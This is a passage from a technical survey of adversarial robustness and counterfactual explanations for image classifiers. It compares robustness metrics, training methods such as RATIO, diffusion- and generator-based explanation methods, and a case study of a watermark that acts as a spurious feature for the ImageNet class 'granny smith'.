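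Woods and colleagues propose that adversarial training stabilizes the direction in which the loss rises fastest, while the penalty stabilizes the whole loss surface. They support this with robustness measurements that do not depend on a single perturbation radius.

### Measuring robustness as an area

Robustness is usually measured as the accuracy that remains when an attacker may change each image by up to a fixed amount. This accuracy depends on the amount chosen, whereas the accuracy-robustness area (ARA) takes all perturbation sizes into account. For each test image, the attack searches for the smallest perturbation that makes the network wrong, and this size is 0 if the network already misclassifies the image. A falling curve shows the share of images still classified correctly under attack at each perturbation size. The attack ARA is the area between this curve and the accuracy of a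 naive classifier, which is 10% on CIFAR-10.

If the curve is roughly a straight line, the area is half the base times the height:

$$\text{ARA} \approx \tfrac{1}{2} \, S \, (A - N)$$

Here $A$ is the accuracy on unaltered images, $N$ is the accuracy of the naive classifier, and $S$ is the RMSE at which the network does no better than the naive classifier. One of the four networks has an accuracy of 68.4% and an $S$ of about 0.07, so the formula gives an area of 0.0204. The measured area is 0.0197.

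A drawback of using attack ARA to judge explanations is that similar classes, such as "truck" and "automobile", can keep it low even when the network recognises both well. The better-than-random variant (BTR ARA) therefore measures how large a change is needed to push the true class's score below chance, which is 0.1 with ten classes. With two classes, the variants are the same.

BTR ARA matched changes in the perturbations' appearance more closely than attack ARA did. When Woods and colleagues raised ψ from 220 to 12,000 with ordinary ReLUs, attack ARA rose only from 0.0083 to 0.0110, while BTR ARA rose from 0.0135 to 0.0347. Many perturbations still looked like noise at the lower strength, but those at the higher strength looked like deliberate changes to the object. Both measures depend on the attack, so an attack that misses small perturbations will make a network look more robust than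 it is.

### Four networks compared

| CIFAR-10 network | Accuracy | Attack ARA | BTR ARA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.2% | 0.0013 | 0.0014 |
| Adversarial training only | 87.4% | 0.0107 | 0.0153 |
| Gradient penalty only | 68.7% | 0.0151 | 0.0423 |
| Both | 68.4% | 0.0197 | 0.0450 |

The last two rows have almost the same accuracy. Between them, adding adversarial training to the penalty raises attack ARA by 30%, but BTR ARA by only 6%. In another pair of networks, with about 79% accuracy, the penalty reached an attack ARA of 0.0163 with adversarial training and 0.0135 with random noise, with nearly equal BTR figures. Adversarial training thus contributes substantially to the resistance to small, well-aimed attacks, while the penalty seems to account for most of the BTR gain.

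The network with both kinds of training makes four times as many mistakes on unaltered photographs as the ordinary one. Woods and colleagues point out that it overtakes the adversarially trained network once an attacker may change images by an RMSE of 0.01, which is practically invisible. This matters for security, but someone who wants to explain decisions about unaltered photographs doesn't benefit from it and ends up explaining a worse classifier.

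On ImageNet, BTR ARA rose from 0.0013 to 0.0282, but accuracy fell from 65.6% to 42.2%. An even stronger penalty, without adversarial training, gave a BTR ARA of 0.0538 and an accuracy of 22.0%. Woods and colleagues found that explanations became simpler and more coherent as the target loss rose, so the pictures can become clearer while the classifier becomes less accurate. Some classes did not improve this way, such as "great white shark", for which the search mostly added water.

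The evidence that BTR ARA predicts good explanations is thin. The method's developers compared the networks' explanations of one photograph for each of ten classes and judged which was most compelling. They chose the network with both kinds of training seven times, the penalty-only network twice and the adversarially trained network once. More examples in the appendix show a similar pattern, but the developers were judging their own method, and they recommend a study with other viewers.

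### Lowering the cost in accuracy

Later work obtained recognisable features at a much smaller cost. Augustin and colleagues added a second term to adversarial training, which uses photographs that belong to none of the classes. They call the procedure RATIO:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{\text{labelled}} \left[ \max_{\lVert z-x \rVert_2 \le \epsilon_i} L(y, z) \right] + \lambda \, \mathbb{E}_{\text{unrelated}} \left[ \max_{\lVert z-x \rVert_2 \le \epsilon_o} L(u, z) \right]$$

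The first term is ordinary adversarial training. The second applies to unrelated images, for which the target $u$ gives every class the same score. The search looks near each of these images for the one on which the network's output is furthest from $u$. This trains the network not to become confident when an unrelated image changes slightly. For CIFAR-10, the unrelated images came from a collection of 80 million small web images, and the search around each was limited to an L2 radius of 1.

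| CIFAR-10 training | Accuracy | Accuracy under attack, L2 norm of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.2% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, radius 0.25 | 94.0% | 65.0% |
| Adversarial, radius 0.5 | 90.8% | 70.4% |
| RATIO, radius 0.25 | 93.5% | 70.5% |
| RATIO, radius 0.5 | 91.1% | 73.3% |

RATIO with the smaller radius matches the robustness of adversarial training with the larger one and loses half as much accuracy. Augustin and colleagues suggest that this is because the network sees more images during training, and both terms of the loss train it to keep its output constant around each image. Even a smaller network trained adversarially on the unrelated images alone kept 52.3% accuracy under attack. RATIO preserves accuracy less well when there are more classes. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, it reached 74.4%, compared with 81.5% for ordinary training.

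These results are not directly comparable with those of the four networks above, because an L2 norm of 0.5 is an RMSE of only 0.009 and the architectures and attacks differ. If accuracy falls linearly with perturbation size, the most robust of the four would have about 61% accuracy at that size, compared with RATIO's 70.5%. Any advantage that network has over RATIO must then be at larger sizes.

Boreiko and colleagues tested how large the training radius has to be. They trained five CIFAR-10 networks that differed only in their L2 training radius, and made explanations with an L2 norm of 2.5. The last column gives the FID, averaged over explanations of ordinary test photographs and of unfamiliar ones.

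| Training radius | Accuracy | Accuracy under attack, L2 norm of 0.5 | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.6% | 61.8% | 34.3 |
| 0.25 | 90.8% | 66.5% | 31.4 |
| 0.5 | 88.8% | 68.6% | 31.7 |
| 0.75 | 84.8% | 67.7% | 32.3 |
| 1.0 | 80.6% | 65.3% | 31.9 |

They judged by eye that a radius of 0.1 was too small, that 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 looked similar, and that 1.0 brought more artefacts. The FID is also worse at 0.1, but not at 1.0, and most of the differences are small. On this evidence, a radius of 0.25 is enough, and it lowers accuracy by less than one percentage point compared with 0.1. These results don't suggest that visible features require a 24-point loss of accuracy.

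A more robust classifier does not necessarily produce better images. In a comparison of seven classifiers, the one with the highest accuracy under L2 attack (81.7%) had an FID of 34.9, while RATIO, at 79.9%, had an FID of 19.1 (lower is better). Brief extra training against several norms improved the first classifier's FID to 26.7, but reduced its accuracy without an attack from 94.7% to 90.8%.

Robust accuracy has improved slowly since then. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests classifiers with AutoAttack, an ensemble of four attacks. On its main CIFAR-10 task, the attacker may change each pixel value by up to 8 of the 255 brightness steps. In June 2026, *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still listed first a very large network by Bartoldson and colleagues, whose reported accuracy under attack in 2024 was about 74%. A much smaller network in the March 2026 snapshot used by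 *Auto-ART* (2026) scores 93.69% on unaltered images and 63.89% under attack. All 98 entries for this task that *VanillaBench* (2026) took from the leaderboard date from 2024 or earlier. The permitted change has an RMSE of at most 0.031, so even the best of these accuracies applies only to changes less than a third as large as an explanation at 0.1.

### Why robust gradients look meaningful

Adversarial training produces gradients that people can recognise, although its objective does not require them. Researchers call such gradients perceptually aligned and now use them well beyond explanation. For example, Bojan, Sellam and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching*, train a classifier adversarially so that its gradient can correct an image generator's output. Researchers are less sure why the alignment occurs.

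Tsipras and colleagues argued that ordinary training teaches a classifier to use any pattern that predicts the label, however faint. An attacker can reverse faint patterns with tiny changes to the image, so adversarial training discourages their use, and the patterns the classifier still uses are more often ones that people also see. If this is right, robust classifiers should be somewhat less accurate. In addition to the comparison of real networks described earlier, they proved that this trade-off exists for a simplified dataset with one fairly reliable feature and many faint ones.

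If the explanation is right, adversarial training should not be the only way to get aligned gradients. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019) also found them with randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and returns the most common answer. They suggested that alignment may be a general property of robust classifiers. The penalty-only network of Woods and colleagues fits this suggestion, but two networks in the comparison by Boreiko and colleagues fit it less well. One, trained with only added noise, kept 71.4% accuracy under L2 attack, but its explanations changed little and contained few features of the target class. The other, adversarially trained using a perceptual distance, kept 62.4% and produced strong artefacts.

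Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2023) trained networks to have aligned gradients, without adversarial training, and found that the networks became more robust. *Jacobian Adversarially Regularized Networks for Robustness* had reported a similar result in 2019 for a classifier trained so that its gradients resembled the input images. The connection between alignment and robustness therefore seems to run in both directions. This makes it less likely that alignment is a by-product of one training recipe, although it does not explain the connection.

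Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023) give the most specific account. Realistic images occupy a thin region, called the data manifold, within the space of all possible images. As *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026) summarises their argument, a classifier that is more robust to changes that leave this region than to changes within it must have gradients that lie approximately along it. In the two-pixel example, the diagonal is the manifold, and both classifiers respond equally to movement along it. The classifier with weights (−20, 27) also responds strongly to movement away from the diagonal, so its gradient points away from real images. The classifier with weights (3.5, 3.5) has no such response, so its gradient follows the diagonal.

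If this account is right, a network can also be too robust, because training that suppresses the response to changes along the manifold also suppresses the features of the classes themselves. Srinivas and colleagues tested networks with gradient penalties, randomised smoothing and adversarial training. They found that alignment increased with robustness off the manifold, but they also identified a range of excessive robustness in which alignment and accuracy got worse. The extra artefacts at a training radius of 1.0 would be expected in that range, though they were judged by eye. The account may also explain why RATIO's pictures are better than those of a more robust network, since RATIO trains the network to give constant answers around images that belong to no class, but nobody in these studies tested that explanation directly.

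### Evidence from digits and tables

Most of this evidence comes from looking at pictures. In a bachelor's thesis at Delft, *Are Neural Networks Robust to Gradient-Based Adversaries Also More Explainable?*, Senthilkumar (2024) measured the effect instead. He trained small networks on handwritten digits and on a table of Californian housing data, each once in the ordinary way and three times against attacks of increasing strength. He generated one set of counterfactuals that stopped at the decision boundary and another that continued until the gradient had almost vanished, which is closer to what a positive explanation does. For each set, he measured the average distance from the 100 nearest real examples of the target class. Smaller distances mean more plausible counterfactuals, and the two datasets use different scales.

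| Data and stopping point | Ordinary | Weak attack | Medium attack | Strong attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, at the boundary | 0.437 | 0.416 | 0.411 | 0.412 |
| Digits, beyond it | 0.390 | 0.262 | 0.236 | 0.221 |
| Housing, at the boundary | 1.673 | 1.390 | 1.224 | 1.196 |
| Housing, beyond it | 2.358 | 2.632 | 2.884 | 2.762 |

For digits, adversarial training made counterfactuals slightly more plausible at the boundary and much more plausible beyond it, where stronger training also helped more. On the housing data it helped only at the boundary, and beyond it every robust network gave less plausible counterfactuals than the ordinary one. Senthilkumar suggests that adversarial training moved the inputs that the network scored as most typical of a class away from the real data. Adversarial training assumes that a slight change to an input does not alter its meaning, which holds less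 well for a row of a table than for a photograph. The strongest training also reduced accuracy from 85.7% to 77.1% on the housing data, but only from 98.1% to 96.9% on digits.

In *Counterfactual Training*, Altmeyer, Buszydlik and colleagues (2026) use counterfactuals to train the network. During training, they repeatedly search for changes that would move examples into other classes, and they use the slightly changed versions from early in each search as adversarial examples. When a search reaches the target class, they adjust the network to raise that class's logit for a real member of the class and lower it for the finished counterfactual. As the counterfactuals become more realistic, the two adjustments begin to cancel out.

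Compared with ordinary training, this reduced the average distance from real examples by about 10% on three of four real tabular datasets and had no clear effect on the fourth. The adversarial part of the training alone also made counterfactuals more plausible on real tabular datasets, including the housing data, in contrast to Senthilkumar's result beyond the boundary. The studies used different distances and adversarial examples, so tabular data may not be a general exception to the pattern. The only images Altmeyer and colleagues tested were handwritten digits. Counterfactuals from the network trained with their method were recognisable as digits, unlike those from the ordinary network, but their distance from real examples fell by only 6%, and a second measure was too noisy to show whether they had improved.

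## Can an ordinary, non-robust classifier be explained this way?

Most image classifiers in use are not robust, and following their gradients to a fixed perturbation size produces static. One can instead explain a robust classifier with the same classes, but the explanation then describes the substitute. *Diffusion-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (Väth, Frühwald and colleagues, 2023) lists an ImageNet accuracy of 57.9% for a robust network from the work of Boreiko and colleagues, and 87.8% for ConvNeXt, an ordinary network. ConvNeXt must therefore be right where the robust network is wrong on at least about 30% of photographs. For those photographs, the substitute's explanation concerns a different answer, and even where the two networks agree, they may do so for different reasons.

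Several methods therefore try to explain the ordinary classifier itself. Nearly all of them use a second model, so it is unclear whether the picture shows the classifier's features or the second model's.

### Penalising changes inside the network

The remedy that adds least is to measure distance differently. Elliott, Law and Russell (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers using Adversarial Perturbations on the Perceptual Ball*, start from the observation that a well-aimed change can grow at every layer of a deep network. If ten layers each double it, it ends up 1,024 times as large. Their search therefore penalises changes in the network's internal features as well as in the pixels:

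$$\min_{x'} \; \big(M(x') - T\big)^2 + \lambda' \sum_{l} \lVert C^{(l)}(x') - C^{(l)}(x) \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert x' - x \rVert_2^2$$

Here $M$ is the output for the originally predicted class minus the highest output among the other classes, $T$ is a negative target, and $C^{(l)}$ contains the outputs of layer $l$. On ImageNet, λ′ is 10,000 and λ is 1, so the search has to change the decision while changing the chosen layers' outputs as little as possible.

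Everything in this formula comes from the classifier being explained. The changes are concentrated on objects, such as a butterfly among flowers, but they are still too faint to see. Elliott and colleagues attribute this to the way slight changes to many pixels add up. They instead show the changes as a heatmap, made by averaging the squared change over the colour channels and blurring the result.

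They tested the heatmaps on 2,000 ImageNet photographs by drawing a box around the largest highlighted region and comparing it with the object's true box. The boxes overlapped too little in 43% of cases, compared with 46% without the internal penalty and 48% for Grad-CAM. A variant that also multiplies the heatmap by the gradient lowered this to 41%. The gain is small, and they chose which layers to penalise using half of these photographs. A heatmap can also score well by covering the whole object, even if the classifier used only part of it. Heatmaps also cannot show what a photograph lacks.

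### Borrowing a robust classifier's gradient

To get visible changes, Augustin and colleagues (2022) use a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise from pictures. It can produce a new picture by starting from pure noise and removing a little at a time. They add noise to the photograph up to the halfway point of that process, then remove it in 100 steps. At each step, the program estimates what the finished picture will look like, computes the gradient of the target class's log-score for that estimate, and shifts the next picture along this gradient and back towards the original. It rescales both shifts to a standard length, so the same settings work for different photographs and classifiers.

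With Swin, an ordinary network, this procedure changed hardly anything that a viewer could see. Augustin and colleagues therefore correct the gradient with the help of a robust classifier. Let $v$ be the gradient of the classifier being explained and $w$ the gradient of the robust one, both scaled to length 1. If the angle between them is more than 30°, the search follows

$$u = \cos 30^\circ \, v + \sin 30^\circ \, \frac{w_\perp}{\lVert w_\perp \rVert}, \qquad w_\perp = w - (w \cdot v)\, v.$$

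The direction $u$ is the closest to $w$ of all directions within 30° of $v$. These directions form a cone around $v$, so the technique is called cone projection. A small enough step along $u$ always raises the explained classifier's score, at 87% of the fastest possible rate.

The two-pixel classifiers with weights (−20, 27) and (3.5, 3.5) show the effect. Their gradients are about 82° apart. With a budget of 0.141, the best change for the first classifier is (−0.084, 0.114), which cone projection replaces with (−0.016, 0.141). The logit then rises by 4.12 instead of 4.75, but the component along the diagonal, where the real images lie, increases from 15% to 62% of the change's length.

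The 30° angle is a compromise. At 15° or less, the pictures often showed no features of the target class. Wider cones also worked, but they allow the search to stray further from the classifier it is meant to explain.

In a user study by Augustin and colleagues, 20 researchers found meaningful features of the target class in 62.0% of the diffusion pictures, compared with 48.4% of pictures from the L1.5 search of Boreiko and colleagues. Both sets of pictures explained a robust classifier, for which the diffusion method does not use cone projection. The study is therefore evidence for the diffusion model, but it does not test how well cone projection explains an ordinary network.

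Farid, Schrodi and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations*, recorded the angle between the two gradients while making 100 pictures and found that it was more than 60° in 97.73% of cases. The robust classifier therefore intervenes at almost every step. One would expect such large angles between unrelated directions in a space with 196,608 dimensions. When they used only the robust classifier, their example pictures came out much the same.

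The formula gives $v$ a weight of 0.87 and the robust classifier's part only 0.5, but the diffusion model probably removes most of the ordinary classifier's contribution as noise, which leaves the robust classifier's contribution visible. Augustin and colleagues found that swapping one robust classifier for another made about as little difference as changing the random seed. But robust classifiers may have similar gradients, so this doesn't show that the features came from the ordinary network.

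### Filtering the attack through a diffusion model

Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2023), in *Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, dispense with the robust classifier. They run an ordinary attack, but pass the image through a diffusion model before the classifier sees it:

$$\min_{x'} \; L\big(F_\tau(x'),\, t\big) + \lambda_d \, d(x', x)$$

The filter $F_\tau$ adds a little noise to the image and removes it again in τ steps, usually five. $L$ is the cross-entropy for the target class $t$, and $d$ is the L1 or squared L2 distance from the original. The filter removes faint speckle, so the search can lower the loss only through changes that survive filtering. The search makes 50 updates, each with a backward pass through the classifier and all five denoising steps. The classifier's weights stay fixed, but the search attacks the classifier and the filter together.

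The diffusion model also makes changes of its own. When the target is a smile, for example, it may alter the person's hair. A second stage removes such changes:

1. Measure how much each pixel differs between the attacked image and the original.
2. Widen the most strongly changed regions with a 15-pixel square, and keep the result as a mask.
3. Add noise to the attacked image and denoise it again, replacing everything outside the mask with the original at every step.

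The finished picture is identical to the photograph outside the mask. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, more than 99% of the pictures changed the classifier's answer about smiling or age. The success rate was lower on ImageNet, where it ranged from 47% to 97% for three pairs of similar classes, such as zebra and sorrel horse, depending on the pair and the distance.

Some of the changes are hard to attribute to the diffusion model. One classifier predicts from street scenes whether a car should go forward or slow down. To change its prediction, the search added traffic-light colours to buildings. A diffusion model that had learned what streets look like would be unlikely to add them there by itself.

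Jeanneret and colleagues also tested two findings with real photographs. Many altered portraits suggested that frowning made the age classifier more likely to label a face "old", so they photographed someone before and after frowning, and the label changed from young to old. Other portraits suggested that the smile classifier responded to high cheekbones and red cheeks. It labeled an unsmiling person with high cheekbones as smiling, and red make-up raised its confidence. Because no generator had altered these photographs, they are better evidence about the classifiers than the altered portraits, even though they show very few people.

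### Deciding which features may change

Farid and colleagues also replace the robust classifier, but they use a diffusion model that can generate images of a named class. The model predicts the noise in an image twice, once with the class name and once without it, and the difference between the predictions points towards images of that class. At each position in the model's compressed version of the image, the method keeps the classifier's gradient if its angle to this direction is below a threshold of 45° to 55°, and otherwise sets it to zero.

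The diffusion model's representation of the class therefore affects the picture only by determining which parts of the classifier's gradient are applied. In a test on 10,000 ImageNet photographs with an ordinary ResNet-50, this filter improved the FID from 21.7 to 14.0, but the share of pictures that reached the target class fell from 98.4% to 83.1%. The filter had evidently removed some of what was affecting the classifier.

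Much of that was probably noise, but the filter cannot distinguish noise from a real feature that the diffusion model rarely generates. Suppose a classifier associates "snowplough" with falling snow, while the diffusion model mostly generates snowploughs on clear days. The filter would then block the snow, which is what someone inspecting the classifier would most want to see.

Farid and colleagues checked some of their interpretations on real photographs. Their counterfactual pictures suggested that ResNet-50 fails to recognise young bald eagles because the birds do not yet have white heads. The network misclassified 88% of the 50 photographs of young eagles they found online. It also misclassified 74% of painted wooden spoons, which it can mistake for maracas, and 48% of closed-toe sandals. These rates confirm that the network has trouble with such objects, but they don't show that the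 missing white head is the cause, since young eagles differ from adults in other ways too.

In *Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering*, Qiao, Liu and colleagues (2025) aim to keep unwanted features out of the explanation. They train a small network to split the classifier's internal features into causal factors, which determine the true label, and spurious factors, which only accompany it. They also train an auxiliary classifier to predict the label from the spurious factors alone. They then run a diffusion-filtered attack much like that of Jeanneret and colleagues, with a penalty for any change in the auxiliary classifier's output.

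Qiao and colleagues accept that the explained classifier may rely on spurious factors but consider it unhelpful to change them. In their example, altering a traffic sign's shape to switch between "stop" and "go" is less informative than altering what is on the sign. That makes sense for someone who wants to know what ought to change in the world, but the penalty suppresses the evidence someone would need to check whether the classifier has learned the wrong thing.

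### Searching a generator's code

Other methods search among the codes from which a generator makes its pictures. Goldwasser and Hooker (2025), in *Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks*, find the code $z$ that best reproduces the photograph, then move it along the classifier's gradient:

$$z \leftarrow z + \eta \, \nabla_z f(G(z))$$

$G$ is the generator, $f$ is the classifier's score and η is the step size. If the original score is below 0.5, the search raises it to 0.75; otherwise, it lowers it to 0.25. The search has no distance penalty to tune. Goldwasser and Hooker describe their method as the first to make counterfactuals with the repeated gradient steps of an attack, but Woods and colleagues did this in 2019. Unlike that earlier work, their method takes the steps in the generator's latent code.

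On handwritten digits, the method lengthened the top-left stroke of a 6 that the network had misclassified as a 0, and the network then classified it correctly. On CelebA portraits, using the StyleGAN3 generator, it changed the outputs of classifiers for smiling, age, gender and attractiveness. Goldwasser and Hooker show examples but did not benchmark the method against a range of others, because they were aiming for ease of use. For some portraits, the generator's closest reproduction already had different eyes or hair. The perturbation is then nonzero before the search begins, and part of the visible change is unrelated to the classifier.

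Searching an autoencoder's code doesn't guarantee visible changes either. When Farid and colleagues followed the gradient in their autoencoder's code without a diffusion model, they got only imperceptible, adversarial changes. Their autoencoder reproduces images almost perfectly, so its code can probably also represent the speckle that fools a classifier. A more compressed code excludes more speckle but reproduces photographs less faithfully.

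*Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics*, published in January 2026, identifies the same weakness. A powerful generator can produce pictures that look realistic and still fool the classifier without meaningful changes. The proposed solution combines a StyleGAN generator with a robust network, which measures distance. The search lays out a path of codes $z_0, \dots, z_T$ from the photograph to a real example of the target class, and first minimises

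$$E = \frac{1}{2} \sum_{i=0}^{T-1} \sum_{k} \frac{w_k}{\Delta t} \, \big\lVert h_k(G(z_{i+1})) - h_k(G(z_i)) \big\rVert_2^2,$$

where $h_k$ lists the robust network's features at layer $k$, $w_k$ keeps large layers from dominating, and Δt is 1/T. This makes the pictures change as smoothly as possible from one end to the other. The search then frees the far end and adds the explained classifier's loss, with gradually increasing weight. At intervals it looks along the path for pictures that the classifier already assigns to the target class, makes the one nearest the photograph the new end point, and continues from there.

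In experiments on three image datasets, this method did better than earlier searches in a generator's code. But the path contains the target class's features from the start, because they come from a real member of that class. The explained classifier influences where the path ends and how its last picture is adjusted. If a path from a cat to a dog changes the ears and the muzzle together, the classifier might be responding to only one of them.

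### The size limit and the two directions

| Method | Added from outside the classifier | Limit on size | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elliott and colleagues | Nothing | Penalties only | Lowers the predicted class |
| Augustin and colleagues | Diffusion model, robust classifier | L1 penalty | Raises a chosen class |
| Farid and colleagues | Diffusion model that knows the classes | L1 penalty | Raises a chosen class |
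| Jeanneret and colleagues | Diffusion model | L1 or L2 penalty, and a mask | Raises a chosen class |
| Goldwasser and Hooker | Generator | None; stops at a set score | Both |
| Qiao and colleagues | Diffusion model, model of spurious factors | L-infinity limit during the attack | Raises a chosen class |
| *Robust Perceptual Geodesics* | Generator, robust network, real example | None; shortens the path | Raises a chosen class |

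The last column matters mainly when there are more than two classes.

None of these methods produces a final image with a chosen perturbation size ρ. Qiao and colleagues cap the change to each pixel value during the attack, but they rework the image afterwards. A viewer therefore can't compare the final scores of two target classes at equal perturbation size. The changes also tend to be larger. On the same robust classifier, the diffusion images of Augustin and colleagues had an average L2 distance of 48 from the originals, compared with 26 for the L1.5 search.

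Shrinking a finished perturbation to the chosen size would keep it within the limit but fade every feature. A change shrunk from an L2 norm of 48 to 12 would keep only a quarter of its strength, and the classifier might no longer respond to it.

### Whose features does the picture show?

The main objection to all of these pictures is that a generator or a robust classifier can add a plausible feature that the explained classifier never used. Väth and colleagues tested this with a randomly weighted network, which could not have used any feature of the class. They applied Augustin and colleagues' diffusion method to this network and to six trained ones, with 300 ImageNet photographs for each. They then used other trained classifiers to test whether the resulting pictures belonged to the target class. The table gives the results for five of the seven networks.

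| Explained network | Own answer is the target, with cone | Same, without cone | Other classifiers see the target, with cone | Same, without cone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 0% | 0% | 14–23% | 0–4% |
| AlexNet | 99% | 98% | 32–43% | 3–10% |
| ConvNeXt | 95% | 83% | 28–54% | 1–20% |
| Swin | 90% | 71% | 30–64% | 1–28% |
| Robust ResNet-50 | 84% | 84% | 66–76% | 65–76% |

With cone projection, up to 23% of the pictures generated to explain a random network passed as the target class. The robust classifier must have supplied those features, since they almost disappeared without the projection.

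The results without the cone, in the same table, are the best reply to the objection. The generated images still changed the ordinary networks' predictions in most cases, but other classifiers rarely recognised the target class in them. A diffusion model alone was not enough to turn these networks' gradients into recognisable features. Without a second, robust model, the explanation accurately shows what changes an ordinary network's output most efficiently, but it is mostly noise.

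Väth and colleagues suggest discarding any picture that the explained classifier doesn't assign to the target class. This would have removed every picture made for the random network. For ConvNeXt, which changed its answer in 83% of cases without the cone, passing this test wouldn't show that a visible feature caused the change. With the cone, a picture can pass because faint noise changes the answer, even if its visible feature contributes little.

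Ntrougkas and colleagues used a stricter check, which copies the changed pixels into the original a few at a time. On its scale from −1 to 1, Jeanneret and colleagues scored up to 0.78 for smiles on CelebA. For zebras and sorrels they scored between −0.45 and −0.25, so on average the classifier still rated the original class above the target while the pixels were being copied. Recolouring a whole horse takes many pixels, so the low score doesn't prove that the visible changes were irrelevant, but it leaves their role unproven, even in the version that changed the answer in 81% of cases.

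The objection is weaker when only the explained classifier guides the changes, as in the method of Jeanneret and colleagues, than when a robust classifier or a real example contributes features of the target class. It still applies, because the diffusion model determines which changes remain and may add its own details to them.

Boreiko and colleagues prefer to search in image space because no second model comes between the classifier and the picture. For a robust classifier, that is a good reason to accept a few artefacts, since it is clearer where the changes come from. The same choice isn't available for an ordinary classifier, and the more convincing findings about such classifiers came from going back to unaltered photographs, as with the frown and the young eagles.

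## Do the images show what the classifier relies on?

If a network scores a photograph 0.10 for "dog" before an explanation method changes it and 0.60 afterwards, the changed pixels together caused the rise. Anyone with access to the network can confirm this by running it on both pictures. Viewers may attribute the rise to a particular visible feature, such as a nose, but this is their own interpretation and can be mistaken even if the scores are correct.

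Woods and colleagues show a CIFAR-10 photograph of a dog that their robust network labelled "bird". From the positive explanation for "dog", they conclude that one key feature prevented the right answer. They say that if a white piece of clothing at the middle left had reached further down, it would have left a black spot resembling a nose. They add that more contrast within the dog would also have helped. The first idea could be tested by extending the clothing in the original photograph, changing nothing else, and checking whether the score for "dog" rises. Until then it is a hypothesis, supported by an image in which many other pixels changed too.

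### The argument against heatmaps

Woods and colleagues argue that changed images reveal what a network relies on and that heatmaps do not. Their argument has three steps:

1. If a heatmap reliably explains a decision, an adversarial example that reverses the decision should mainly change the regions the heatmap marks.
2. On a lung X-ray, the adversarial example changed other regions.
3. The heatmaps therefore did not reliably show the main factors behind the decision.

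The network searched 247 chest X-rays for nodules, 154 of which contain one. It could mark five points per X-ray and found 66% of the nodules, where a nodule counted as found if its centre lay within 2.5 cm of any point. On the test X-ray, LIME selected patches that made no intuitive sense. Grad-CAM highlighted the nodule's high-contrast border, which seemed a reasonable feature for the network to use. An imperceptible perturbation then reversed the network's prediction, and the perturbation's location matched neither heatmap.

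The second step relies on a visual comparison of one X-ray. The first step is even weaker, because a heatmap and an adversarial example can measure different things about the same image. Suppose a classifier's logit is $2x_1 + 3x_2$ and the two pixels have brightnesses of 0.9 and 0.1. The first pixel contributes 1.8 to the logit and the second 0.3, so a heatmap of contributions highlights the first. But the most effective small perturbation changes the second pixel 1.5 times as much as the first. Both results are correct, and the disagreement can't come from a linear approximation because the classifier is itself linear.

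Grad-CAM resembles the map of contributions because it multiplies each filter's weight by the filter's response at each location. Where no filter responds, the Grad-CAM map stays blank, even if the network is very sensitive to changes there. LIME measures the effect of turning whole patches grey, a far larger change than adversarial speckle.

Woods and colleagues also object that an imperceptible change to the input invalidates the entire heatmap. But the same change reverses the network's decision, and an explanation of the new decision should differ from an explanation of the old one. The instability therefore comes from the network. A changed image would not have been a better explanation here, because following this network's gradient produces the same kind of speckle.

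Woods and colleagues' comparisons on robust networks are more persuasive. For the CIFAR-10 photograph of a cat, Grad-CAM marked mostly the same area for "cat" as for "truck", while the two positive explanations differed completely. On ImageNet, their network mistook a closely cropped Cairn terrier for a lighter, which they attributed to the pattern of the clothing behind the dog. Here too, the perturbations did not match the regions Grad-CAM highlighted. They point out that Grad-CAM uses a linear approximation at the original image, whereas their search recomputes the gradient as the image changes, so it can describe how the network behaves further from the photograph. These examples show that changed images contain more detail than heatmaps, but they don't establish that a viewer interprets the detail correctly.

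### The watermark behind "granny smith"

The best evidence that such an interpretation can be right comes from Boreiko and colleagues, who found a spurious feature, a pattern that a classifier has tied to a class although it is not part of the object. Their positive explanations for "granny smith", the apple variety, repeatedly contained marks that looked like text. In one case, the robust network gave a photograph of a bell pepper a score of 0.95 for "bell pepper". The changed image, with its text-like marks, scored 0.94 for "granny smith".

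Almost none of the class's training photographs showed text as part of the scene, so Boreiko and colleagues suspected watermarks. They looked through all 1,300 photographs and found watermarks on 90. The watermark of the picture agency iStockphoto was on 53, only 4% of the class. Other ImageNet classes also contain watermarked photographs, but only this class seemed to have so many with the same mark.

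They then tested the idea by adding a simulated iStockphoto watermark to the test images. The watermark alone changed the classifier's prediction for the bell pepper to "granny smith", with a score of 0.65. This experiment separates the watermark's effect from that of the rest of the perturbation, which a changed image alone cannot do. They repeated the experiment across the test set with three networks.

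| Network | Accuracy on all classes | "Granny smith" precision | "Granny smith" recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet-50 | 57.5% → 50.4% | 61.1% → 43.8% | 73.3% → 70.0% |
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | 76.0% → 62.3% | 90.3% → 53.2% | 93.3% → 83.3% |
| EfficientNet-B7, a stronger ordinary network | 86.6% → 84.1% | 90.3% → 68.3% | 93.3% → 93.3% |

Precision is the share of images labelled "granny smith" that show one, and recall is the share of real Granny Smiths that receive the label. Precision fell mainly because the watermark caused the classifier to label other objects "granny smith". This is better evidence of bias in the training photographs than the drop in overall accuracy, because the watermark contains nothing typical of an apple. It does contain lines typical of bows, safety pins and reels, which could cause mistakes without any such bias.

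The percentages also indicate the size of the effect. They are consistent with a test set containing 30 Granny Smiths. If so, the number of other objects labelled "granny smith" rose from 14 to 27 for the robust network, from 3 to 22 for the ordinary ResNet-50, and from 3 to 13 for EfficientNet-B7. These are few images for a test set covering 1,000 classes. The watermark changes the predicted label only when the photograph is already close enough to being classified as "granny smith", although it may raise the score for that class in many more photographs.

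### Why the transfer to ordinary networks matters

Boreiko and colleagues made their explanations with the robust network, the least accurate of the three. An explanation of a robust substitute can suggest what to test in an ordinary network, though it does not directly explain that network. Once they had identified the watermark, they could add it to photographs and run any classifier on them, even one whose gradient does not produce a readable picture.

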